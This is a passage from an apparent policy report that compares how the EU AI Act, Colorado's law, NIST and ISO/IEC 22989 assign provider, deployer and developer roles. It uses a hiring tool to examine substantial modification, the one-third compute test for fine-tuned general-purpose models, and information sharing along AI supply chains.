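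The municipality's recruitment tool involved outside human assessors, another group that none of the four schemes clearly describes. Software scored most answers, but the vendor sent some interviews to these assessors. The software scored each answer separately, after a translation step that removed some clues about the candidate's language. The assessors read the whole interview, which left more room for bias. The recruiters' screen did not show whether a person or a model had produced a score.

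These assessors judge candidates rather than AI systems, so they are not evaluators in the ISO or NIST sense. The vendor is still the provider of the tool, but it could argue that a score written by a person is not the output of an AI system. An applicant harmed by such a score might then not be covered by rules that would have applied if the software had made the same mistake.

### What each scheme regulates

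The four vocabularies also define roles in relation to different things: systems and general-purpose models in the AI Act, covered ADMT and its components in Colorado's law, the stages of a system's life in NIST's framework, and mostly products and services in ISO/IEC 22989.

If the vendor switches off the ranking, so that the tool only summarises applications for recruiters, the vendor is still a provider under the AI Act and the employer is still a deployer. They may have fewer duties, though, if the tool is no longer high-risk.

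In Colorado the roles would probably disappear, because they exist only if the tool is a covered ADMT. The statute excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It also excludes actions in which a system summarises information without producing a score, ranking or similar inference that materially influences the decision. A company's permanent list of its legal roles could therefore become inaccurate for Denver when someone changes a setting.

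### Where a model ends and a system begins

The consultancy's fine-tuned model raises a problem within the AI Act because Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model with certain properties but does not define "AI model". Sun and colleagues, whose March 2026 paper *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* supplied the definitions used earlier, looked elsewhere for a definition.

The researchers searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37. In these papers and in official documents, mainly from the EU, the United States and China, they found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, with some counted twice. Their search favoured English sources, and because of paywalls they could often read only previews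 or quotations of standards.

The OECD's definitions, which shaped most of the official ones, drew on a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In that book, a model is a representation of the world that a machine uses to select an action, whereas a modern language model produces the answer itself. ISO/IEC 22989 keeps the older meaning, while the OECD's 2024 explanation of its definition uses the word in both senses.

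Sun and colleagues' own definition, which limits the model to trained parameters and their architecture, gives these results for the hiring tool:

| Element | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| The lab's trained parameters | Yes |
| The consultancy's fine-tuning, even if it sits in a small add-on (an "adapter") | Yes |
| The vendor's standing instructions on how to score candidates | No, only of the system |
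| A database of job descriptions that the tool consults | No, only of the system |
| A filter that removes some applications before the model sees them | Perhaps, if somebody trained it |

The vendor might have obtained much the same ranking by writing longer instructions instead of paying for fine-tuning, and the applicant would notice no difference. But fine-tuning changes the model and could make someone the provider of a new model, depending partly on how much computing power it took. New instructions change only the system.

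The paper predicts three kinds of failure where this line is unclear: misallocated duties, duplicated work and enforcement gaps. Any of them could affect the hiring tool. A regulator might treat the vendor's instructions as a change to the model and demand documents that only the lab can write. The lab and the vendor might both test a safety filter that the lab sells with its model. The lab might disown the fine-tuned model, while the consultancy says it only adapted the lab's work and the vendor accepts responsibility only for the system.

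That gap might leave no one responsible for the duties on general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training content. But the vendor would still have to meet the requirements for a high-risk system once they apply in December 2027, and those requirements do more to help a rejected applicant.

None of the paper's three real cases shows a duty lapsing in this way. In the AlienChat case, the court found the app's developers responsible without needing a statutory definition of a model. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 partly because of how OpenAI had collected training data. OpenAI had made both the model and the service, so nobody could dispute which company had to respond.

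The third case concerns Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A US settlement limited access to its database of faceprints but did not restrict its algorithm, so the company could still sell the algorithm without the database in much of the country. Treating the database and algorithm separately changed what Clearview could sell, but Sun and colleagues attribute the company's different treatment across countries mainly to privacy law. They also concede that their definitions do not determine how much modification creates a new model.

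The boundary problem would exist even if the AI Act were the only AI law. Aligning the Act's role names with those of ISO/IEC 22989 would not solve it. The Commission could reduce it by defining "AI model" in its guidelines, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

### Whether a clash of words can remove a duty

A good objection to worrying about these mismatches is that conflicting terms usually add cost rather than remove duties, because voluntary standards bind nobody and each law uses its own definitions. The employer in Denver must explain a rejection because Colorado's statute makes it a deployer, even though ISO/IEC 22989 calls it a customer. A label under one law also does not cancel a duty under another. Colorado's statute provides that complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law.

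The municipality's experience supports the objection. Brännström and colleagues treated the vendor as the provider and the municipality as the deployer throughout, and they report no dispute about those roles, but responsibility was still blurred. Recruiters could not edit the scores, so accepting the ranking took much less work than challenging it. The vendor declared that its tool only supported recruiters and made no decisions. The researchers observe that this statement both promoted human oversight and deferred responsibility to the municipality. The vendor's risk assessment did not fully address the human assessors or recruiters' tendency to defer to the software.

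Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines to clarify who was responsible for what, without needing new definitions. One of the researchers co-owns the firm that carried out the audit, which is a reason to discount their account of the audit's usefulness, but not their description of the tool.

The objection is correct about what the statutes require but weaker about what companies do, because their staff often work from contracts, audit checklists and certificates rather than statutes.

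Contracts are the most plausible way for a confusing term to lead to a neglected duty. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a catalogue page for ISO/IEC 22989, recommends using the standard to draft procurement requirements and contract clauses. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) calls the seller "Provider" and the buyer "Customer", whatever their roles under the AI Act. Oracle promises in its terms to comply with AI laws that expressly apply to its service and "impose obligations directly upon Oracle in its role".

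If the consultancy used a clause like Oracle's, it might promise the vendor nothing about the AI Act, because it may have no role under the Act. A vendor that had read the clause as a general promise of compliance might discover this only when a regulator asked for the training records. The contract wording is real, but this scenario is hypothetical. The parties can avoid the problem by specifying who will do each task. Sun and colleagues also accept that companies may divide responsibilities by contract, as long as an identifiable party bears each obligation.

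Audits could go wrong in a similar way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) are for auditing organisations that consume AI services. They suit the employer as long as it uses the tool as sold. If the employer had the tool retrained on its own hiring records, an auditor who still treated the employer as a customer might not ask who had tested the new version.

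Certification carries the same risk because, according to Bastion, a company's role determines which requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 apply to it. A consultancy that called itself a partner might face fewer questions about testing than one that called itself a producer. None of these documents reports an audit or certification that failed because of a role name. But such failures seldom become public, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they don't happen.

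Some statutes borrow from standards, but so far they have taken little of the vocabulary. Texas's law and Colorado's repealed act refer to NIST's guidance as evidence of good risk management, but they do not take their definitions of "developer" or "deployer" from it. A company therefore cannot avoid being a developer or deployer under Texas law by citing NIST's list of tasks.

Europe's harmonised standards could matter more, because following them will create a legal presumption of compliance. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, warn that the terms in these standards may not be fully consistent with the Act. Suppose a final standard assigned a test to the "developer", and the vendor took that to mean the consultancy. The vendor could follow the standard in good faith and benefit from the presumption without running a test that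 the Act requires of it. This responsibility gap is hypothetical, and the drafts that Nannini and colleagues described make it less likely, because they address their requirements to the provider as the AI Act defines it.

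## How modifying a system moves duties to another company

In the hiring example, each company's role depended on what it built, sold or used, but roles can also change after the sale. Under the AI Act, an employer that alters the vendor's tool may become its provider and take on duties it had left to the vendor. General-purpose models have a separate test, and Colorado has its own rule.

### Three ways to become the provider

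Article 25(1) of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party. Such a company takes on the provider's duties in Article 16 if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
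3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider says the system is meant.

Rebranding is the easiest of these to recognise, but the rule on it applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. If a recruitment agency sells a vendor's tool under its own brand, and their contract leaves testing to the vendor, this wording could mean that the vendor is legally responsible for testing, or only that the vendor does the work while the agency answers to the authorities. The second reading fits the Act better, because under Article 25(2) the vendor is no longer the provider after the rebranding, with no exception for contracts.

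A company can change a system's purpose without changing the technology. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and turns it into a recruiting tool. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company does not modify the model, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The case is harder when staff gradually start using an ordinary office AI assistant for high-risk tasks, which a later section covers.

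Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the content. These companies would benefit from Schnurr's advice that routine updates should not trigger new duties, but the examples are useful whether or not one accepts that advice.

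### What the first provider still owes

After any of the three changes, the company that first sold the system is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it remains the provider of the copies that other customers have not changed. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help the new provider needs to comply.

The 2026 amendments spelled out what this help includes, where relevant:

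- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's requirements;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Just before the final text appeared, Schnurr asked which documents and what kinds of access the law would require. The list answers part of that question, but it sets no deadline or price, and Article 25(5) still protects trade secrets. The word "known" also limits what a new provider can learn, because a vendor that never checked how its tool ranks older applicants has no known failure to report.

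The duty to help has a large exception for cases where the first provider "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This wording makes sense only for the third trigger, because in the first two the system is already high-risk. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk hiring tool can therefore insist on the vendor's help, but the company that built a recruiting tool from a chat system may have no right to help.

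That company would still have to complete a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It could run its own tests, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. It might also get documentation about the underlying model, since Article 53 requires most providers of general-purpose models to give it to companies that build on them. But this documentation would not describe the filters and instructions that the chat system's maker had added. Article 25(4) requires written agreements with suppliers and has no matching exception. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use might still have to help under that paragraph.

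The exception is defensible because, without it, the maker of a cheap chat assistant could have to give documents and testing access to every customer that used it to screen job applicants. A company that ignores a clear restriction has also created its own difficulty, and if it cannot complete the assessment, it cannot lawfully use the tool for recruitment.

However, adding a one-sentence restriction to an acceptable-use policy (a supplier's terms on what its system may not be used for) takes almost no effort, so most suppliers of general-purpose systems have a reason to include one. If such a sentence is enough, the exception could cover most changes of purpose. According to Schnurr, the Act leaves open what form the restriction must take and whether the supplier must back it with technical safeguards. This creates a responsibility gap within the AI Act itself, because the company that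 clearly holds the duty may lack the information to perform it. Applicants are at greatest risk when the company does not realise that it has become a provider and so never attempts the assessment.

The original provider may not realise it either. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about the change, and a provider with thousands of customers cannot easily watch what each one does. The vendor might keep updating a tool that the employer has substantially modified. Read literally, Article 25 could then make the vendor the provider again if one of those updates was itself a substantial modification. A contract requiring each side to announce its changes would avoid most of this confusion.

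### When a modification is substantial

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change made after a system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose the system was assessed for. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

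The idea comes from EU product safety law. The test in the Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law is roughly whether a change takes a product outside its original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. Under the guide, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking job applicants. The vendor had the system assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor did not foresee these changes in the assessment, they probably count as a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider.

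Four smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr leaves them open, and the arguments in the table are only the most obvious ones.

| Change | For calling it substantial | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The assessment covered only entry-level jobs | The data, functions and general use are the same |
| The retailer periodically retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned for retraining |
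| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people get interviews | The vendor supplied the controls for doing this |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for such updates |

If the vendor's assessment covered annual retraining and set limits on how much accuracy could change, the retailer can retrain the system within those limits and remain a deployer. If the assessment did not mention retraining, the same work could make the retailer a provider. The retailer should be able to check which case applies before retraining, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any changes that the provider determined beforehand.

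The scoring weights raise a similar problem. A vendor that offers a slider for them has presumably foreseen that customers will move it, but may have tested only the default setting. The vendor could prevent the dispute by limiting the slider to the range it has tested.

Unlike the other changes, the vendor makes the model swap itself, so no duties move to the retailer. The lab that trained the newer model does not become the provider of the hiring tool. The vendor must decide whether the swap requires a new assessment.

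Vendors therefore have some control over who must reassess a system when it changes. A broad initial assessment costs more but lets customers make more changes without becoming providers. A narrow one is cheaper, but customers must reassess the system if their changes go beyond it, and the vendor must reassess its own updates more often. A large retailer can ask for a broad assessment, while a small one may find out how narrow the assessment was only after retraining the tool.

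A series of small updates can also move the tool well away from the version the vendor assessed, even though each update might stay within the rules. The definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for judging several changes together.

The second trigger is also limited to systems that are already high-risk. A vendor may classify its tool as not high-risk on the ground that it only prepares information for a recruiter. A customer that then makes major changes without altering the tool's purpose does not become a provider under Article 25(1)(b). If an authority later rejects the vendor's classification, the vendor must correct the system, but the Act does not specify how this affects the role of a customer that modified it in the meantime.

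The date of a modification can be uncertain. Software companies often send a random share of users to a new version to see how it performs. If the vendor does this with real applicants, it might be testing the new version or already supplying it. Article 60 permits real-world tests of high-risk systems before release, subject to a plan, registration, informed consent and other safeguards. A vendor that skipped those steps because it saw the trial as ordinary development might have put a substantially modified system into service.

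No authority has had to decide any of these cases under the AI Act, because its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The definition of substantial modification will also matter for older systems, which lose their exemption after a "significant" design change. Recital 177 equates such a change with a substantial modification.

### An update that affects other systems

Schnurr's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a surgical patient's risk of major complications and of death within 30 days. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and sounds an alarm when their vital signs worsen, with tighter limits for high-risk patients than for the rest. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment.

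The provider of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C were tuned to the old scores, and System C has become less reliable although nobody changed it. A patient whom System A used to rate as high-risk may now fall into a lower class, and System C will then wait longer before it sounds the alarm.

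Article 25(1) does not settle who is responsible here. The provider of A improved its product according to its plan, and the providers of B and C modified nothing. The hospital connected the systems, but Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the companies that supply the components and the organisation that combines them.

Article 72 requires providers to look for such problems by monitoring high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, analysing how they interact with other AI systems. The hospital must also monitor the systems and suspend any that present a risk. But the provider of C may not know that A's scores have changed, and the hospital may know about the update but not how C sets its alarm. The problem is again missing information more than the definition of roles, and it would exist even if the AI Act were the only AI law. In this invented example, a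 well-run hospital would retest the whole chain after an update, but the rules on modification would not require it to.

### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Article 25(1) covers systems, and the AI Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

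A modifier often cannot know or estimate the original figure. In that case the guidelines supply a substitute:

- For a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

The law firm Slaughter and May gives the same figures in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* and calls the threshold quite high.

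An example shows how high it is. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A consultancy then fine-tunes the whole model on 50,000 past job applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 150 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

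| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Substitute line, if the original figure is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The consultancy's fine-tuning | 150 million | 6.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The fine-tuning used 1/100,000 of the original computation. To reach the one-third threshold, the consultancy would need about 33,000 times as much data, or 1.7 billion applications. Even the substitute threshold is more than 500 times the computation the consultancy used. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would not put the consultancy over either threshold.

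A company that modifies a model rarely benefits from not knowing the original figure. In this example, the substitute threshold is 63 times lower than the real one, so a company that had to use it would become a provider sooner.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has limited duties if the model poses no systemic risk. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need cover only the data it added. It must also appoint an authorised representative if it is outside the EU. The extra duties for models with systemic risk apply in full. The Commission presumes that such a model still poses systemic risk after a large modification, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

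For the original developer, however, the Commission treats all work on a model after the main training run, including work others do on the developer's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer can therefore train the model further by any amount without creating a new one, but it must keep the documentation up to date.

It can also be hard to tell who modified a model. Many labs let customers upload examples to fine-tune a model on the lab's computers. The guidelines suggest that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor in these cases, so the lab might count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, likewise says it is "not always clear" whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and recommends that they settle the question by contract.

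Duties on a model can move to another company even when nobody modifies the model. If a lab outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market in its terms, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat the second company as the provider of the model. That company would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen, and the limit for modifiers would not help because it has modified nothing. This resembles the exception in Article 25(2), where a supplier's statement also leaves another company with duties and little information.

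### Whether computing power measures the change in risk

The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Its main advantage is that a company can usually estimate it without testing the model. A relative threshold is also equally strict for large and small models, because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computation for a larger model. A modification that exceeds the threshold has probably used a lot of new data, so the public has reason to want a summary of that data.

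A threshold based on computing power can be a misleading measure of risk. A company might use enormous computing power to improve a model's Finnish and barely change how dangerous it is. Another might use a few thousand examples to train the model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons, which matters far more for safety but falls well below the threshold. Other changes need no training. Schnurr lists new tools, revised standing instructions and altered safety filters among the changes that can affect a system's risk.

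The one-third test determines only who owes the duties for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25(1), have no computing threshold, so the weakness matters less for the job applicant.

It matters more for the most capable models. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risks, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This expectation is fair when the developer runs the model and can watch what customers do with it. Once others can download the model, the developer may foresee a dangerous modification but be unable to prevent it.

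The test is only indicative. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The modifier would have little warning. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and describes it as mainly meant for the future.

### Colorado's rule on modification

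Colorado's law defines an "intentional and substantial modification" only in terms of use, as a deliberate change that materially alters how the system is used, judged by its purpose, documentation, advertising, configuration or contracts. Whoever makes such a change is a developer if the system becomes a covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as a result.

In Denver, however, retraining the tool on newer applications would leave its use unchanged, so the retailer would remain a deployer even if the tool became much less accurate for some groups. The vendor would remain the developer and have to describe the tool's known limitations, but it may know nothing about the retrained version. The retailer would have to keep records, which may include a log of changes, but the law does not require anyone to describe how the retraining changed the tool.

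Colorado's law covers the vendor's model swap more clearly than the AI Act does. A vendor must notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of any update that it knows or should know is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance. Public release notes are enough if the vendor also tells each deployer directly that the notes are available. The retailer would not learn from the notice whether the new version was fair, but it would know that it needed to check.

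When an outside company's modification changes the use, Colorado releases the "preceding developer". This exclusion should protect the lab in the hiring example. Unlike Article 25(2), it doesn't require the released developer to hand over documents or give access for testing. It also isn't limited to the modified copy. Read literally, it could let a single customer's modification release the vendor from its duties to every other customer. A court would probably reject that reading, but the AI Act avoids the problem with the phrase "that specific AI system".

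A second drafting problem, harder to dismiss than the first, may leave a modified system with no developer. Suppose the Denver landlord from an earlier section adapts its tenant-scoring software to rank applicants for maintenance jobs. The vendor is no longer the developer for this use, because the landlord changed the software's purpose. But the landlord may not be a developer either. The software was already a covered ADMT, so it did not "become" one, and the landlord uses the new version only internally.

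Colorado's statute would then, by itself, leave the hiring tool with a deployer and no developer. The landlord would still have to notify rejected applicants and explain the software's role, but nobody would owe the landlord documentation or notice of updates. The exclusion for internal use would probably still apply even if the software became newly covered when the landlord used it for a new kind of decision.

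### Guidelines that have not appeared

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In September 2025 the Commission's AI Office told EU countries that it would separate its guidance on which systems are high-risk from its guidance on obligations along the supply chain (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*). Both subjects were also on the Commission's list of planned guidelines (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*).

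The Commission published a draft of its classification guidelines in May 2026, more than three months after the guidelines were due. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk and leaves the obligations for later. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on modification or supply-chain responsibilities.

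That leaves about a year before the first high-risk duties apply. A retailer choosing a hiring tool now might still be using it well after that date, but has to negotiate a contract without knowing whether retraining will make it a provider. Guidance on related EU laws offers some help. The guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and minor software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart. The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does, and under its draft guidance the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes known risks more likely or more serious. Schnurr recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds, since a cybersecurity test cannot determine when a shift in accuracy between groups of applicants is too large.

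## How information is meant to reach the company that holds the duty

A company can know its duties and still be unable to perform them because another company has the necessary information. In the hospital example, the provider of the alarm system may never have learned that someone else's risk scores had changed. Similarly, the hiring tool's vendor must manage the tool's risks and describe its limitations, but only the lab knows how it trained the underlying model and what it found in its own tests.

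The AI Act has three main ways to pass this information along the supply chain, while Colorado's law relies on a single documentation duty. All of them work best when two companies have a contract and each knows what the other is doing.

### Three channels in the AI Act

Article 53(1)(b) requires the lab to give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their AI systems. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on that list, so the lab could cover every item without revealing how the model treats older applicants. The vendor could argue that it needs those results to comply, but the same article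 protects the lab's trade secrets.

Article 13 covers the next step, in which information passes from the vendor to the employer. The tool must come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. When appropriate, they must also describe how well the tool performs for particular groups. The vendor can pass on only what it knows, so anything missing from the lab's documentation may also be missing from the instructions the employer receives.

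Article 25(4) is meant to provide whatever the standard documents leave out. The provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with each company that supplies something used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which already included systems, tools, services, components and processes. This mostly removed doubt about whether models were covered, since the article's exception for open-source suppliers already treated general-purpose models as components.

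Article 25(4) sets no price or deadline for this help, and it does not specify what happens if the two companies cannot agree. Like Article 13, it does not yet apply to the hiring tool, so no one has seen how such agreements work under the Act.

### What the vendor cannot find out alone

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers might share for several of the high-risk duties. It belongs to the same company-supported CERRE series as the paper on modification. The table applies the paper's proposals to the hiring tool. The last column is a rough judgement about whether the vendor could meet each duty without its suppliers' help.

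| Vendor's duty | What it may need from suppliers | Could it manage alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Risks they have identified, and their tests and safeguards | Partly, by testing the finished tool |
| Check data (Article 10) | The content, quality and gaps of data they used, and any checks for bias | Not for data it never held |
| Ensure accuracy and security (Article 15) | Performance in different settings, known weaknesses, updates | Mostly for accuracy, less for security |
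| Keep logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Records that their own computers generate | Only for logs under its own control |
| Monitor the tool and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Problems in other customers' systems that use the same model | Only for problems in its own tool |

The vendor depends on the lab least for accuracy, because it can run thousands of invented applications through the finished tool and compare the rankings by age or sex. If it skips those tests, the lab not sharing information is a poor excuse.

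The vendor depends more on others to learn about incidents. If another of the lab's customers discovers that the model marks people down for career breaks, the vendor may not notice the same fault for months unless somebody tells it. Schnurr points out that Article 73 makes providers cooperate with authorities investigating a serious incident but puts no equivalent duty on their suppliers, who must help only as far as Article 25(4) requires.

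Schnurr recommends an agreement under which the supplier both answers the provider's requests and sends notices unprompted, because the provider can't ask about a problem it doesn't know exists. To send those notices, the supplier must keep an up-to-date list of every customer with a high-risk system.

### Direct and step-by-step flows

In the original hiring example, the lab sells access to its model under its own name, so the vendor at least knows whom to ask. Many supply chains have another company in between. Schnurr describes a high-risk system built on one company's product that runs another company's model, and gives Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model, as an example of such a product. If the vendor built its hiring tool on an office assistant of this kind, information about the model could reach it in two ways:

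- In a direct flow, the lab and the assistant's maker each inform the vendor separately. Schnurr calls this "bilateral".
- In a step-by-step flow, the lab informs the assistant's maker, which passes on what the vendor needs. Schnurr calls this "sequential".

The wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct flow, because it mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. But the vendor may have no dealings with the lab and may not know which lab's model the assistant runs. The same problem can arise when a company rents a model through a cloud service, because its only contract may be with the cloud company.

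Schnurr prefers the step-by-step flow because it follows existing contracts, needs fewer contracts overall, and adapts when a company changes supplier. Recital 88 gives this reading some support. It refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", wording that may exclude a model that someone else put into the assistant.

The step-by-step flow is weak because each company can pass on only what it has received and thought relevant. The maker of an office assistant has little reason to ask the lab about career breaks. If the vendor raises the question, the assistant's maker can forward it, but Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) is "largely silent" on what the lab then owes. Article 53(1)(b) entitles the assistant's maker to the model's standard documentation, but the lab wrote that for every kind of use, and it may not cover hiring.

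Schnurr would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could exclude high-risk use in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of and accepted it. This would protect a lab that did not know its model was ranking job applicants, but the vendor would keep all its duties and lose any claim on the lab under Article 25(4). The step-by-step flow is more realistic than dozens of separate agreements, but unless the lab has a clear duty to answer questions from further down the chain, the vendor could be responsible for facts it has no right to obtain.

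### Suppliers that neither side can see

The vendor can see the company it buys from and perhaps one company beyond it. The lab has the same difficulty seeing down the chain to the companies that it supplies indirectly. Researchers call this limit on how much of its supply chain a company can see the "accountability horizon", a term Schnurr takes from earlier work on algorithms.

Outsiders have even less information. In the data Cen and colleagues collected from public documents, more than half of the organisations appear in fewer than three entries. A small vendor would probably learn little about its suppliers' suppliers from press releases.

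AI agents make the problem harder because some of their suppliers change from one task to the next. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and can carry out actions, for instance by calling other software. A hiring agent might search the web for each applicant and use what it finds in the ranking. The search engine then affects who gets an interview, but its operator does not know that it is part of a hiring tool. The connection exists only while the agent is running, so the two companies have no opportunity to negotiate a written agreement.

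Schnurr leaves open whether Article 25(4) covers such services. Free access does not bring them within the open-source exception, because they seldom come with an open-source licence. Read literally, the article might require the vendor to have an agreement with the operator of every website whose service the agent uses, which would be unworkable. The vendor could restrict the agent to a short list of services with which it has contracts. That would make the agent less useful, but the restriction seems reasonable for a tool that decides who gets a job interview.

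### Trade secrets and unequal bargaining power

A lab may have the information the vendor needs but refuse to share it, because test results can reveal weaknesses to competitors and a list of security flaws would help attackers. Under Recital 88, suppliers' duty to share information should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets.

In the binding text, Article 25(5) protects trade secrets against paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, which requires written agreements. This looks like a drafting slip, because paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and does not require anyone to share anything. A lab could still rely on the recital and general trade-secret law, but the vendor could argue that paragraph 4 has no express exception.

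Confidentiality agreements can resolve many of these disputes. For the most sensitive material, Schnurr suggests the supplier could inform a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the vendor. But Article 25(4) requires the supplier to give the information to the provider, so giving it to a regulator would not clearly satisfy the duty.

Suppliers can also fairly object that a lab with thousands of customers could spend a lot of time on vague or speculative questions. Schnurr argues that the lab should have to answer only requests tied to a specific duty, and that a provider can reasonably ask for more when the input has a large influence on the system's risks. The provider usually has to show that influence, which is difficult before it has seen the information.

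How much information a company gets then depends largely on its bargaining power. A bank can refuse to buy until the lab answers its questions. A vendor with ten employees will probably receive the standard documents and a link to the terms of service. The vendor could choose a more open supplier at the start, and Schnurr expects this to give suppliers some incentive to cooperate. That incentive is weaker once the vendor has built its product around one model.

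### Colorado's documentation duty

In Colorado, information goes from the developer straight to the deployer. Under section 6-1-1702 of the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, the hiring tool's vendor must give the Denver employer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the vendor knows them;
- its known limitations;
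- instructions for using and monitoring it and, where applicable, for human review;
- whatever else the employer reasonably needs to make its own disclosures to applicants.

Much of what Colorado requires resembles Article 13 of the EU AI Act, but the AI Act also requires the vendor to test the tool's accuracy. Colorado requires the vendor to disclose only the limitations it already knows about. Because the requirements overlap, an employer with offices in the EU and Colorado could use the vendor's European instructions in Denver.

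As with the landlord's software, the documentation duty covers only technology marketed, contracted or otherwise supplied for consequential decisions. Another subsection extends the section to a developer that learns its technology is being used for such decisions, but only when that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. If an employer ranks applicants with an assistant sold for drafting emails, the assistant's developer therefore owes the employer no documentation, even after learning of the use. The employer must still explain to rejected applicants what part the assistant played.

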